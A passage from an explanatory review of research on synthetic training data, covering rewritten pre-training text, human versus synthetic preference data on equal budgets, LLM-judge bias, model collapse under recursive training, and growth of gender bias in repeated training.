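| DCLM alone | 13.8 | 9.3 | 7.4 | 42.6 |

Scores on tests of everyday common sense fell in every format. HellaSwag tests whether a model can continue an ordinary scene sensibly, and PIQA tests whether it knows how to do simple physical tasks. Web pages often mention everyday activities like washing a dog in passing, but people seldom write FAQs about them. Scores on SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension, also fell sharply for FAQs and tutorials.

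For the same reason, training on "high-quality" natural text does not give the best results on every benchmark. Models trained on pages with the lowest educational ratings scored higher than those trained on pages with the highest on both HellaSwag (9.0 to 7.5) and PIQA (6.3 to 5.7), although they did much worse overall. Filtering for educational text removes some of the text from which models learn about ordinary life, and rewriting the remaining text as lessons will not restore it.

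The averages also need careful interpretation, because SQuAD alone accounts for more than half of the maths format's lead over DCLM. Niklaus and colleagues warn that synthetic text in a benchmark's format can raise scores without being better training data in general.

The same caution applies to their finding that generators larger than about 1 billion parameters bring no further benefit. With the maths prompt, text from the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model led to an average score of 15.3, against 14.8 for the 27-billion version. But as the generator grew, scores on GSM8K, a test of school maths, rose steadily from 12.4 to 14.3, while SQuAD scores fell from 53.8 to 42.1. A developer who cared mainly about maths could reasonably choose the larger model.

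The best generator was SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that follows instructions rather loosely. Only 57% of the equations in its maths problems were correct, compared with 79% for a Qwen 3 model of the same size. Yet across the four formats, models trained on SmolLM2's text averaged 16.6, compared with 14.5 for those trained on Qwen 3's. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of SmolLM2's text. Of 10,000 maths texts from Qwen 3, 7,619 began with the same ten characters, a form of repetition they call template collapse.

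This fits the K2 Team's argument that a document with a wrong answer can still be useful, but it is weak evidence that wrong answers do no harm. Both groups of models scored between 11 and 12 on GSM8K, barely above DCLM's 10.9, so the test could hardly have detected any damage to their arithmetic.

### Why the results differ

Niklaus and colleagues also varied the synthetic share from 10% to 90%. The average score rose from 15.1 at 10% to 15.8 at 30%, then levelled off at around 16.8 between 60% and 80%. Kang and colleagues' figure of 30% is much lower, but the two teams measured different things. A model needs plenty of natural prose in its training data to predict natural prose well, while training on many questions and answers helps it on a benchmark made of questions. There may be no single best ratio for a developer who wants a model to do well at both.

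In August 2026, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues reported in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that they found almost no difference between real and synthetic data when they continued the training of Steerling-8B, a model whose design lets people trace its outputs to concepts and training data. They did three short runs, one with real web pages, one with synthetic questions and answers based on such pages, and one with both. The model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 44.0%, 44.1% and 43.9% respectively.

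The stage of training explains much of this. The runs took place in mid-training, after the model had already trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens, 498 billion of them synthetic. Even the "real" run therefore started from a model trained on a large amount of synthetic text. Each run added only 10 billion tokens, and about half of those appear to have been the same maths text in all three. The text that differed between runs was therefore equal to about 0.4% of the earlier training text. The shared maths text probably also produced most of the improvement, since GSM8K scores roughly tripled in every run.

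The near-tie is also partly luck. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, the model trained on synthetic text solved about nine and the one trained on real text about six. Without that three-problem difference, real text would have had a small lead. Madsen and colleagues chose real text for the full mid-training run because it did slightly better on MMLU and GSM8K.

The benefit of rewriting also depends on the quality and supply of natural text. Kang and colleagues compared rewrites with an unfiltered crawl, so their generator was cleaning up the web text as well as rephrasing it. Nguyen and colleagues used good natural text but had too little of it. Steerling's real pages had already passed a quality filter, and its training runs were short enough that the pages did not need to be repeated many times. Rewriting seems to help most when natural text is messy or scarce, so a leading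 developer with a well-filtered crawl should expect a smaller gain than the headline figures.

### Synthetic answers and overconfidence

Benchmarks measure how often a model is right, but a reliable model should also be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. The four pre-training comparisons did not measure calibration. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2025) did, but it studied fine-tuning on particular tasks.

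They used expected calibration error, which sorts answers into ten groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\left|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

where *B_m* is one group and *N* is the total number of answers. If a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence and gets 72 right, the error is 0.08. If it gets 66 right, the error is 0.14.

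Du and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on tasks such as school maths and programming. Each model then wrote new examples with answers, which made up 0% to 50% of the data it was next trained on. With 30% synthetic data, the 6.9-billion-parameter model's calibration error on maths rose from 0.08 to 0.14 after one round and 0.28 after three. The researchers conclude that a synthetic share of up to 20% is safe, that damage accelerates beyond 30%, and that worsening calibration is an early sign that accuracy will fall.

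The experiment does not show that those thresholds apply to rewritten web pages. Du and colleagues deliberately left the synthetic answers unfiltered, and the 6.9-billion model got only 24% of the maths test right. If it did about as well on its own problems, about three-quarters of its synthetic answers were wrong, so at a 30% synthetic share, more than a fifth of the training examples had wrong answers. By contrast, a model that rewrites a page has the facts in front of it. The study also reports no run that removed real examples without replacing them, so some of the decline could come from having less real data.

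The thresholds are shaky even for fine-tuning, because the published numbers conflict. For the 6.9-billion model on maths, after one round at 30%, one table gives an accuracy of 19.3% and another gives 23.8%. The early-warning claim depends on the second figure. If the first is right, accuracy fell by a fifth at the same time as calibration worsened, and there was no warning. Du and colleagues also offer a formula for the safe share:

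$$12\%+3.5\%\times\log_{10}(N/10^9)$$

where *N* is now the number of parameters. For the 12-billion model this gives about 16%, but they state a safe share of 27% for that model. And although they write that performance stays within 3% of the baseline at a 20% share, the programming score fell from 18.9 to 17.6, a relative drop of 7%.

It is still plausible that a model trained on its own unchecked answers becomes overconfident, and measuring calibration after each round of training takes few resources. But these figures are not a sound basis for setting a limit on synthetic pre-training data.

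### Why these experiments do not measure user satisfaction

No users talked to any of these models, most of which were base models. The researchers measured how well the models predicted existing text or answered test questions. A tenant who asks for an email about a deposit cares about its tone and length, which depend heavily on post-training. A base model trained on billions of questions and answers might make a better assistant after post-training, or it might keep a stiff, encyclopaedic style that users dislike, and its MMLU score would not show which.

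To find out, a developer would have to pre-train two models that differ only in their share of rewritten text, give both the same post-training, and compare them in an A/B test, which randomly assigns each user to one of the models.

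## Human and synthetic preference data on the same budget

Researchers comparing synthetic and human-annotated data for post-training have usually used the same number of examples of each, although one human-annotated example can cost as much as a hundred synthetic ones. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) instead compared the two on the same budget.

The Georgia Tech team started with three base models: Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They trained each one for two tasks, answering requests helpfully and summarising Reddit posts. In every run, the model first imitated the preferred responses from one set of preference pairs (SFT) and then trained on the same pairs in full (DPO).

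An 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 wrote all the synthetic text. For helpfulness, the team gave it a random persona and had it invent a conversation of one to three turns, with two candidate answers to the last message. For summarisation, it invented a Reddit post and summarised it twice. Qwen 3 32B then compared each pair of candidates 32 times in random order, and the label was decided by majority vote.

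At commercial prices, this cost $0.0102 per pair for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation. Writing the pairs for the whole helpfulness set cost about $16, and judging them cost $1,053. With one vote per pair instead of 32, each helpfulness pair would have cost about a twentieth of a cent, but the labels would have been noisier.

For human data the team assumed a price of $1.30 per example. The table shows what each budget buys at these prices.

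| Budget | Human examples | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Synthetic summarisation pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | about 39,000 | about 21,000 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 52,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not run | not run |

An LLM judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, compared each trained model's responses to 2,048 test prompts with reference responses that people had preferred in older datasets. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model won, so 0.5 means its responses were as good as the references.

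### What the money bought

Synthetic data produced most of its improvement in helpfulness within the first few hundred dollars, and most of its improvement in summarisation within the first $100. After that, results levelled off or got worse. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness dropped from 0.876 to 0.794 at $1,000, while the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that later examples add little because they all come from one small generator and one labelling judge. They suggest tracking broken-off answers as a simple warning sign.

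Human data produced little improvement at first, but results kept improving as the budget grew. Up to $1,000, models trained on HelpSteer3, the best of the human helpfulness datasets, stayed close to their starting performance. With $13,000 of human data, Llama and Qwen surpassed their best results from synthetic data on helpfulness, but Olmo did not. On summarisation, human data did not catch up with synthetic data for any of the three models.

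The training settings partly explain the slow start. With 76 examples, batches of 16 and two passes through the data, a model gets about ten updates in each stage, compared with more than 12,000 updates for $1,000 of synthetic helpfulness data. Ten updates can hardly teach a base model to be an assistant, whether people or a model wrote the examples. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, also found that SFT alone works best when data is scarce, so someone with only $100 for human data should probably skip DPO.

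Price explains only part of the gap, because the synthetic examples also seem to have been better one for one on this task. About $200 buys 10,000 synthetic summarisation pairs, as many as the human side got for $13,000, and the synthetic results were already close to their peak at that number. A likely reason is the age of the summaries. The human dataset, TL;DR, consists largely of people's judgments about summaries that OpenAI's models wrote in 2020, while the synthetic summaries came from a much newer model. The experiment therefore compares old text with new text as well as human judgment with a model's.

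The assumed price of $1.30 is rough. Banerjee and colleagues derived it from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers. They divided the project's labour cost, at least $60,000, by the number of conversations. But most workers received $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, and every turn produced a comparison, so a single comparison could cost well under a dollar. HelpSteer3 probably cost much more than $1.30 per example, because three to five annotators judged every pair and wrote a short justification each time (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference*).

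These doubts hardly affect the main result. The pattern was the same at any price between $1.00 and $1.60. Human examples would have to cost 4 cents each for 10,000 of them to match the $400 cost of the synthetic data.

### When a little human data made a model worse

Before training, Olmo and Llama could barely summarise. Qwen already could, but a small amount of human data damaged this ability. Banerjee and colleagues tested extra budget levels to see when it would recover.

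| Human examples | Cost | Qwen's win rate on summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 0.41 |
| 76 | $100 | 0.33 |
| 230 | $300 | 0.20 |
| 769 | $1,000 | 0.28 |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 0.31 |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 0.52 |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 0.53 |

Qwen needed about 6,000 examples, or $7,800, to return to its starting performance. The researchers' explanation is that a small dataset disrupts an existing skill before there is enough data to build a better one. This is plausible, though a little surprising here, because the training examples and the test came from the same dataset. Leading models also have many skills to lose when post-training begins, so Qwen's curve may be more relevant to their developers than the other two curves.

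### Why mixing the two did not help

A developer might hope to get the best of both by splitting the budget. If α is the share of the money that goes to human data, *n* the number of examples and *c* the price of one, then

$$\frac{n_{\text{human}}}{n_{\text{synthetic}}}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{synthetic}}}{c_{\text{human}}}$$

A human preference example for helpfulness costs about 130 times as much as a synthetic one. The table shows the formula's results for a $13,000 budget, with synthetic pairs priced at one cent each.

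| Human/synthetic split of the money | Human examples | Synthetic examples | Synthetic per human example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 9,000 | 130,000 | 14.4 |
| 95/5 | 9,500 | 65,000 | 6.8 |
| 99/1 | 9,900 | 13,000 | 1.3 |

Spending 90% of the budget on human data therefore produces a dataset that is about 94% synthetic. Banerjee and colleagues calculated this 90/10 case but trained models only on splits from 95/5 to 99/1, where the human examples were less outnumbered.

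The mixtures almost always did worse than the better of the two pure sources, and sometimes worse than both. For Llama on summarisation, every mixture scored between 0.52 and 0.56, against 0.59 for human data alone and 0.72 for synthetic data alone. The 0.72 is the best synthetic result at any budget up to $1,000, since the team did no $13,000 synthetic run. The mixtures contained $130 to $650 of synthetic data, which would probably have scored higher by itself, so adding $12,000 or more of human examples seems to have lowered the score.

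Mixtures of natural and rewritten text did better in the pre-training experiments, but there the model was learning from documents on every subject. Here it was learning one way of responding, and the two sources gave it different examples to imitate. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a mixture may simply dilute the better source. Their result is a good reason not to mix two preference datasets in proportion to their budgets, but it is little evidence about more careful ways of combining them.

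### The trouble with Reddit votes

The human datasets differed greatly. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) was the unreliable one. Models trained on it for helpfulness performed worse than their untrained versions in all three families.

SHP takes its preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, not from annotators following instructions. A comment counts as preferred if it got a higher score than another comment on the same post despite appearing later. Scores partly reflect helpfulness, but also jokes, visibility and forum customs. The comments also do not read like an assistant's answers, so the model learns the wrong style during SFT. The researchers restricted the data to four question-and-answer forums, including AskBaking and AskEngineers, and kept at most one pair per post, using only pairs in which one score was more than twice the other. This did not close the gap with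 HelpSteer3.

HelpSteer3, a very different set of human data, took its prompts from real chatbot conversations. Seventeen language models wrote the answers, and annotators compared them in pairs under written guidelines. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most and dropped the pair if even those differed widely.

None of these datasets contains user feedback on a chatbot. Most record annotators' judgments, and the Reddit votes come from forum readers, most of whom had not asked the question. The experiment therefore cannot show the return on money spent collecting real users' reactions, which Meta has used as a reward signal.

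### How far to trust the judge

Every win rate in the experiment depends on the LLM judge. To check the judge, two of the paper's authors independently judged the same 50 comparisons for each task. The table gives the rate of agreement, followed by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement).

| Who was compared | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
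|---|---|---|
| The two people | 80% (0.58) | 60% (0.21) |
| First person and the judge | 72% (0.43) | 78% (0.56) |
| Second person and the judge | 76% (0.50) | 66% (0.30) |

The judge agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. With only 50 comparisons, though, a figure such as 76% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. On summarisation, where synthetic data had its clearest win, the two people agreed on only 60% of the comparisons. Chance alone would give about 50%, so human agreement was a weak standard for assessing the judge on that task.

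*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) gives more reassuring evidence about LLM judges. Four annotators and an LLM judge compared models trained on different sets of preference labels, and the people and the judge agreed on which model was better in all six comparisons, each based on 250 pairs of responses. That agreement may not carry over to the Georgia Tech experiment, which varied whether people or models wrote the training text as well as the labels, because LLM judges may favor text written by models.

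*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) measured language models' preference for model-written text using summaries of 100 news articles. Two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, acted as judges and compared human summaries with summaries by several language models. The model-written summaries' average preference score was higher than the human summaries' by 0.56 with the smaller judge and 0.62 with the larger one. Since each judge's scores average 0.5 overall, the human summaries must have scored about 0.05 with the smaller judge and below 0.01 with the larger one, so the judges almost never chose them.

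This could mean that the judges were biased or that the model-written summaries were better, and the study did not measure which ones people preferred. Fine-tuning the judges on human-written answers lowered the difference to −0.01 for the smaller judge and 0.50 for the larger one. Afterwards, the smaller judge gave every source almost exactly even odds, so it may have lost the ability to tell good summaries from bad ones rather than become less biased.

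A judge may favour models trained on its own output or that of a related model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small "student" models on 30,000 answers each from one of three "teachers", GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, and then using the teachers as judges. The paper's score measures how far a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across two judges, as a percentage of that average. For example, if the teacher gives a student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives it 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

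For students based on Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6% when GPT-4o and Gemini were the two judges, but about zero when the judges were GPT-4o and Llama. It fell to 8.9% when the judges came from the same series as the teachers, and to 2.8% when they were more distantly related. It grew with the share of synthetic data in the training set, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared. Students trained by SFT had much higher scores than students trained by DPO (23.6% against 5.2%), probably because SFT teaches a student to copy the teacher's style.

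Banerjee and colleagues reduced this risk by taking the generator, the labelling judge and the evaluation judge from three different model families. They could not eliminate it, because developers rarely disclose whose outputs their models were trained on. A bias towards long answers probably does not explain the helpfulness results, because models trained on synthetic data wrote shorter answers, averaging 82 tokens against 288 for models trained on HelpSteer3.

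The instructions for judging summaries are more of a problem. They required the judge to put no weight on whether a summary "reads like something a human would write" or captures the poster's tone. But other researchers have used matching the original post's style as one criterion with the TL;DR dataset, and human data could plausibly teach it. The judge also had to reject summaries longer than the post. This probably hurt the models trained on human data, whose summaries averaged 213 tokens, compared with 92 for models trained on synthetic data.

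The result at small budgets should still hold, because judge bias cannot plausibly explain why Llama got almost nothing from $1,000 of human summaries but a win rate of around 0.7 from a few hundred dollars of synthetic ones. The gap between 0.59 and 0.72 at the top is much less certain, since a moderate preference for synthetic style in the judge could account for a good part of it.

### Sending only the hard cases to people

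A developer can have a model label everything and then ask people only about the labels that are probably wrong, which is better than splitting the budget between people and models. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this kind developed at Microsoft.

GPT-4o first chooses the better response in every pair. The developer trains a reward model on these choices, then subtracts its score for each rejected response from its score for the chosen one. A large positive difference suggests that GPT-4o's label was right, while a strongly negative one suggests that it was wrong, so the developer reverses it. Human annotators label a batch of the pairs in between, and their labels count four times when the reward model trains again. After several rounds, the final reward model labels the whole dataset.

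The table shows how often models trained by DPO on the resulting labels beat a model trained only with SFT, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations.

| Source of the labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random pairs sent to people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with selected pairs sent to people | 58.1% | 62.3% |
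| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

People labelled only selected pairs, 6% of those in HH-RLHF and 7% in TL;DR, yet this gave better results than having people label every pair. Having people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs helped much less.

This fits with the failure of the Georgia Tech mixtures, because Xu and colleagues combined only the labels. All their models trained on the same conversations, so they had no second writing style to imitate. The method is still not cheap. HH-RLHF has 161,000 training pairs, so 6% is about 9,700 human labels, which would cost roughly $12,600 at $1.30 each. That is far less than the $209,000 it would cost to label every pair, but about as much as the largest budget in the Georgia Tech experiment.

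The experiment also makes the method look better than it should, because no annotators took part. The "human" labels came from the existing datasets, after a reward model had reversed the 20% to 25% that conflicted with its own scores. Real annotators would have received the hardest pairs, where they make the most mistakes. With the original labels, the fully human sets scored 51.0% and 59.4%, barely above GPT-4o alone.

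*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used human annotators to build training data for reward models. Filtering new preference pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be noise, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar pairs that people had already labelled improved their filtering by 0.9 points, which makes it a cheap way to get more use from each human judgment.

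The gain depended heavily on how much help the annotators had. It was 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, 1.1 when they also had guidance written by a model for each pair, and 3.2 when they could also use search engines and AI assistants. The best human labels were therefore partly the work of models, whereas the HelpSteer3 project had banned such help. These figures measure how well a reward model picks the better response, and a chatbot trained with it might improve by more or less.

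Selection can also improve mixtures of whole datasets. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) examined five public preference datasets, with labels from both people and models. In four of them, an independent reward model's scores matched only 70% to 80% of the recorded choices. The researchers then selected pairs from all five by prompt quality, task type and reward model score. Their mixture was 30% smaller than the best single dataset and outperformed it on key benchmarks.

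## Training repeatedly on a model's own output

A model trained partly on synthetic text may later write training text for its successor. Losses too small to matter in one round can then add up over many rounds and cause model collapse. The simplest case of model collapse does not involve language.

### Collapse in a bell curve

Suppose a model consists of two numbers, the mean and variance of a normal distribution (the bell curve). The first model's numbers are calculated from *n* real measurements, such as people's heights. Each later model's numbers are calculated from *n* new samples drawn from the previous model's curve, without returning to the real data.

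Each fit tends to underestimate the variance slightly, because samples lie closer to their own average, x̄, than to the true mean, μ:

$$\sum (x_i-\mu)^2=\sum (x_i-\bar x)^2+n(\bar x-\mu)^2$$

If the true variance is σ², the left side is *n*σ² on average. The last term is σ² on average, because the mean of *n* samples has a variance of σ²/*n*. That leaves (*n* − 1)σ² for the middle term, and dividing by *n* gives an expected fitted variance of (1 − 1/*n*)σ². The next round loses the same fraction again, so after *t* fits

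$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2]=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^t\sigma_0^2$$

With 100 samples, the expected loss is 1% per round. After 100 rounds, 0.99¹⁰⁰ or about 0.37 of the variance remains.

Statisticians often correct the underestimate of variance by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, but this does not prevent collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the expected variance then stays constant while the variance in each run still shrinks towards zero. This is possible because the random changes multiply. A variance that rises by half in one round and falls by half in the next ends at 75% of its original value. The average over many runs stays constant only because a few runs have very large variances.

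Extreme heights disappear first. When the variance falls to 0.37 of its original value, the standard deviation falls to about 0.61 of its own. A height that was three standard deviations from the mean is then almost five away, and the frequency of heights at least that far from the mean drops from about 1 in 370 to less than one in a million. Heights near the average become more common.

Rare words are even more vulnerable. If a word does not appear in one round's samples, a model that only counts words gives it a probability of zero, so the word can never return. Under Suresh and colleagues' formula, a word that appeared once in the original text has about a 16% chance of surviving ten rounds. A word that appeared ten times has an 82% chance, and one that appeared 100 times is almost certain to survive.

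Collapse from sampling alone is slow because the number of rounds it takes grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, *n*. A developer with trillions of tokens would hardly notice the effect on common words. But real models also make systematic errors, and developers rarely sample from them neutrally.

### The experiment that raised the alarm

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) brought the problem to wide attention. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and used the model to generate the next 64 tokens for each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset and repeated the process, running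 each experiment five times.

They measured perplexity on real Wikipedia articles, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning OPT-125m on real articles reduced its perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on synthetic text, performance worsened "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". The size of the decline is uncertain because it is unclear how the 20 relates to the earlier 34. Even a rise of 28 points, from 34 to 62, would leave the later models far better at predicting Wikipedia text than OPT-125m was before fine-tuning. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the decline was minor.

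The published samples are more alarming than the averages. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled sentences about architecture, while the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Discouraging the models from repeating themselves did not help, and it doubled the perplexity.

Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which probably made the degradation worse. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation, so every round it leaves out unusual text beyond what is lost by chance. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that data from genuine human interactions with AI systems will become more valuable as synthetic text fills the web.

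### Adding to the old data instead of replacing it

In the main experiment, each generation's output replaced the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that old text stays on the internet when a new model appears. They tested what happens when each generation's output is added to the existing data.

Their mathematical result concerns linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from *d* input variables. Each generation contributes *T* data points, with random noise of variance σ². When new data replaces the old, the test error after *k* generations is

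$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times k$$

When data accumulates, it is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{k^2}\right)$$

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The new data makes up half of the training set in the second generation, a third in the third, and so on, so its noise affects the fit less each time. These fractions are squared in the sum because the error is squared.

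The table gives error as a multiple of the first model's error. The middle row is a control in which developers still discard the old data but generate as much synthetic data as the accumulating set would contain.

| Method | Generation 1 | Generation 10 | Generation 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Replace, with growing synthetic datasets | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Accumulate | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 |

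With accumulation, the error levels off at about 64% above the first model's. *Universality of the $\pi^2/6$ Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the analysis to a much wider class of models, provided the samples are large.

For the language-model test, Gerstgrasser and colleagues used TinyStories, 470 million tokens of stories at a kindergarten reading level. They trained a new model from scratch in each generation. The table shows the loss on held-out stories, where lower is better.

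| Model | First generation | Fourth, accumulating | Fourth, replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

The accumulating models even improved slightly, perhaps because the fourth generation trained on four times as much text. But extra text alone does not explain the difference, since the smallest model's loss still rose to 2.18 when the researchers gave it the same amount of purely synthetic text.

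Replacing the old data did far more damage when the synthetic text was sampled at a low temperature, which makes a model favour its most likely tokens. By the fourth generation, the smallest model's loss had reached 5.82 with replacement but only 1.75 with accumulation, so keeping the old data protected the model even from badly chosen synthetic text.

TinyStories is an easy test, however, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, and simple stories contain few rare facts or unusual styles to lose. In a test on photographs of faces, accumulation preserved the main differences between faces, but the models no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories. Average error can therefore stay low while uncommon details disappear.

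### Accumulating data on a fixed training budget

If each generation of models trains on all the data produced so far, the compute needed for training grows without limit. In *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared three methods: replacing the data at each generation, accumulating it, and accumulating it but training each model on a random sample of fixed size.

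For the bell curve, they worked out exactly how much variance survives if data accumulates forever:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_\infty^2]}{\sigma_0^2}=\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})}{\pi/\sqrt{n}}$$

For *n* = 100 this is about 0.98, so keeping the data preserves about 98% of the variance indefinitely. Replacing the data leaves 37% after 100 rounds and eventually none.

Kazdan and colleagues compared the three methods in five settings, including fine-tuning Google's Gemma 2 models and training small models on TinyStories. With a fixed budget, errors rose faster than with full accumulation but more slowly than with replacement, and they usually levelled off. Even with full accumulation, errors can grow without limit in kernel density estimation, which draws a smooth curve through data points. This growth is very slow, and making the smoothing finer as data accumulates can prevent it.

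The fixed budget seems the closest of the three to how developers build pre-training corpora. They keep old web pages, add new ones and train on a subset that fits the budget. But budgets also grow. Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama and 15 trillion for Llama 3, so practice probably lies between the fixed budget and full accumulation. Developers also select text by quality, not at random, and the web contains new human writing as well as the output of many models. Nobody outside the companies can measure the combined effect of these factors.

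Post-training may be closer to replacing data than accumulating it, because a developer with a better model has good reason to discard the old model's example answers and generate new ones. OpenAI used several GPT-5 models to generate data for GPT-6 Astra, which is compatible with either practice.

Kazdan and colleagues also varied the mixture of original and synthetic examples when fine-tuning a 2-billion-parameter Gemma. Adding about 1,000 synthetic examples helped when there were 1,024 or fewer original ones, but when there were more originals, extra synthetic examples almost always did harm. The test favoured the original data, because it measured how well the model predicted held-out examples from the same dataset.

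### How much new human text is enough?

The experiments above add no new real data after the first generation, although people continue to write. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analyse a bell curve whose training set grows by a mixture of real and synthetic samples, with no labels to tell them apart. They prove that any fixed share of real data, however small, eventually brings the fitted curve back to the true one. The share can even shrink towards zero, if it does so slowly enough. With batches of equal size, the condition is that

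$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\frac{\text{share of real data in round } t}{t}$$

grows without limit. A constant share of 1% satisfies this, but a share that falls in proportion to 1/*t* does not.

Convergence can take a very long time. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the mean converges at the best possible rate, and halving its squared error takes about twice as many rounds. With 90% synthetic data, it takes about 32 times as many. A developer who can detect and remove synthetic text would therefore still benefit from doing so, even though it isn't necessary to avoid collapse.

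Other theorists are more pessimistic. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. The disagreement is partly about what counts as collapse and where the synthetic data comes from. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, the generator improves along with the data, so its errors shrink. Adding more text from a generator with a permanent flaw cannot remove the flaw. Neither case closely matches a leading lab, which improves its generators but may pass on some of the same mistakes each time.

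### Social bias can grow before benchmarks reveal it

Collapse removes rare cases, which in many occupations include people of one gender. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, August 2026) tested whether repeated training strengthens the association between gender and occupation. The experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and 27,752 real biographies divided equally among 28 professions.

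After training on the real biographies, the model wrote new ones, which replaced the old training data in the next round. In the "seeded" version, it received the first 30 tokens of each real biography and wrote the rest, so just over half of the text was synthetic on average. In the "few-shot" version, it received three real examples and wrote a whole biography. The researchers ran each version in two ways, either continuing to train the latest model or going back to an earlier starting point in each round.

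To measure bias, they asked the model to choose between two professions for a real biography, such as nurse or physician. For each profession they subtracted the model's accuracy on women's biographies from its accuracy on men's, then combined the differences:

$$\text{Gap}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{c=1}^{28}\left(\text{accuracy}_{c,\text{men}}-\text{accuracy}_{c,\text{women}}\right)^2}$$

A gap of zero would mean equal accuracy for men and women in every profession. The table compares the seeded version under continued training to a control group that trained repeatedly on the real biographies. Each cell gives the gap in percentage points, then the score on MMLU, the general exam benchmark.

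| Total rounds of training | Synthetic after the first round | Real biographies only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.2 / 42.1% | 13.2 / 42.1% |
| 2 | 15.8 / 42.0% | 12.6 / 40.3% |
| 3 | 15.4 / 39.5% | 11.3 / 38.2% |
| 4 | 15.9 / 35.5% | 12.4 / 36.3% |
| 5 | 20.4 / 33.8% | 12.6 / 34.6% |
| 6 | 19.4 / 32.1% | not reported |

MMLU scores were a poor indicator of the harm. After one round of synthetic training, the gap had already grown by 2.7 points, but MMLU had barely moved. MMLU fell sharply later, but it fell almost as much in the control group, where the gap did not grow, so most of the decline probably came from repeatedly training a small model on biographies. Accuracy at choosing professions was no better as a warning. In the fifth round, when the gap was widest, accuracy was 81.9%, higher than at the start.

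Perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6, but Proskurina and colleagues measured it on each round's own training text, so the drop may only mean that the synthetic biographies had become more predictable.

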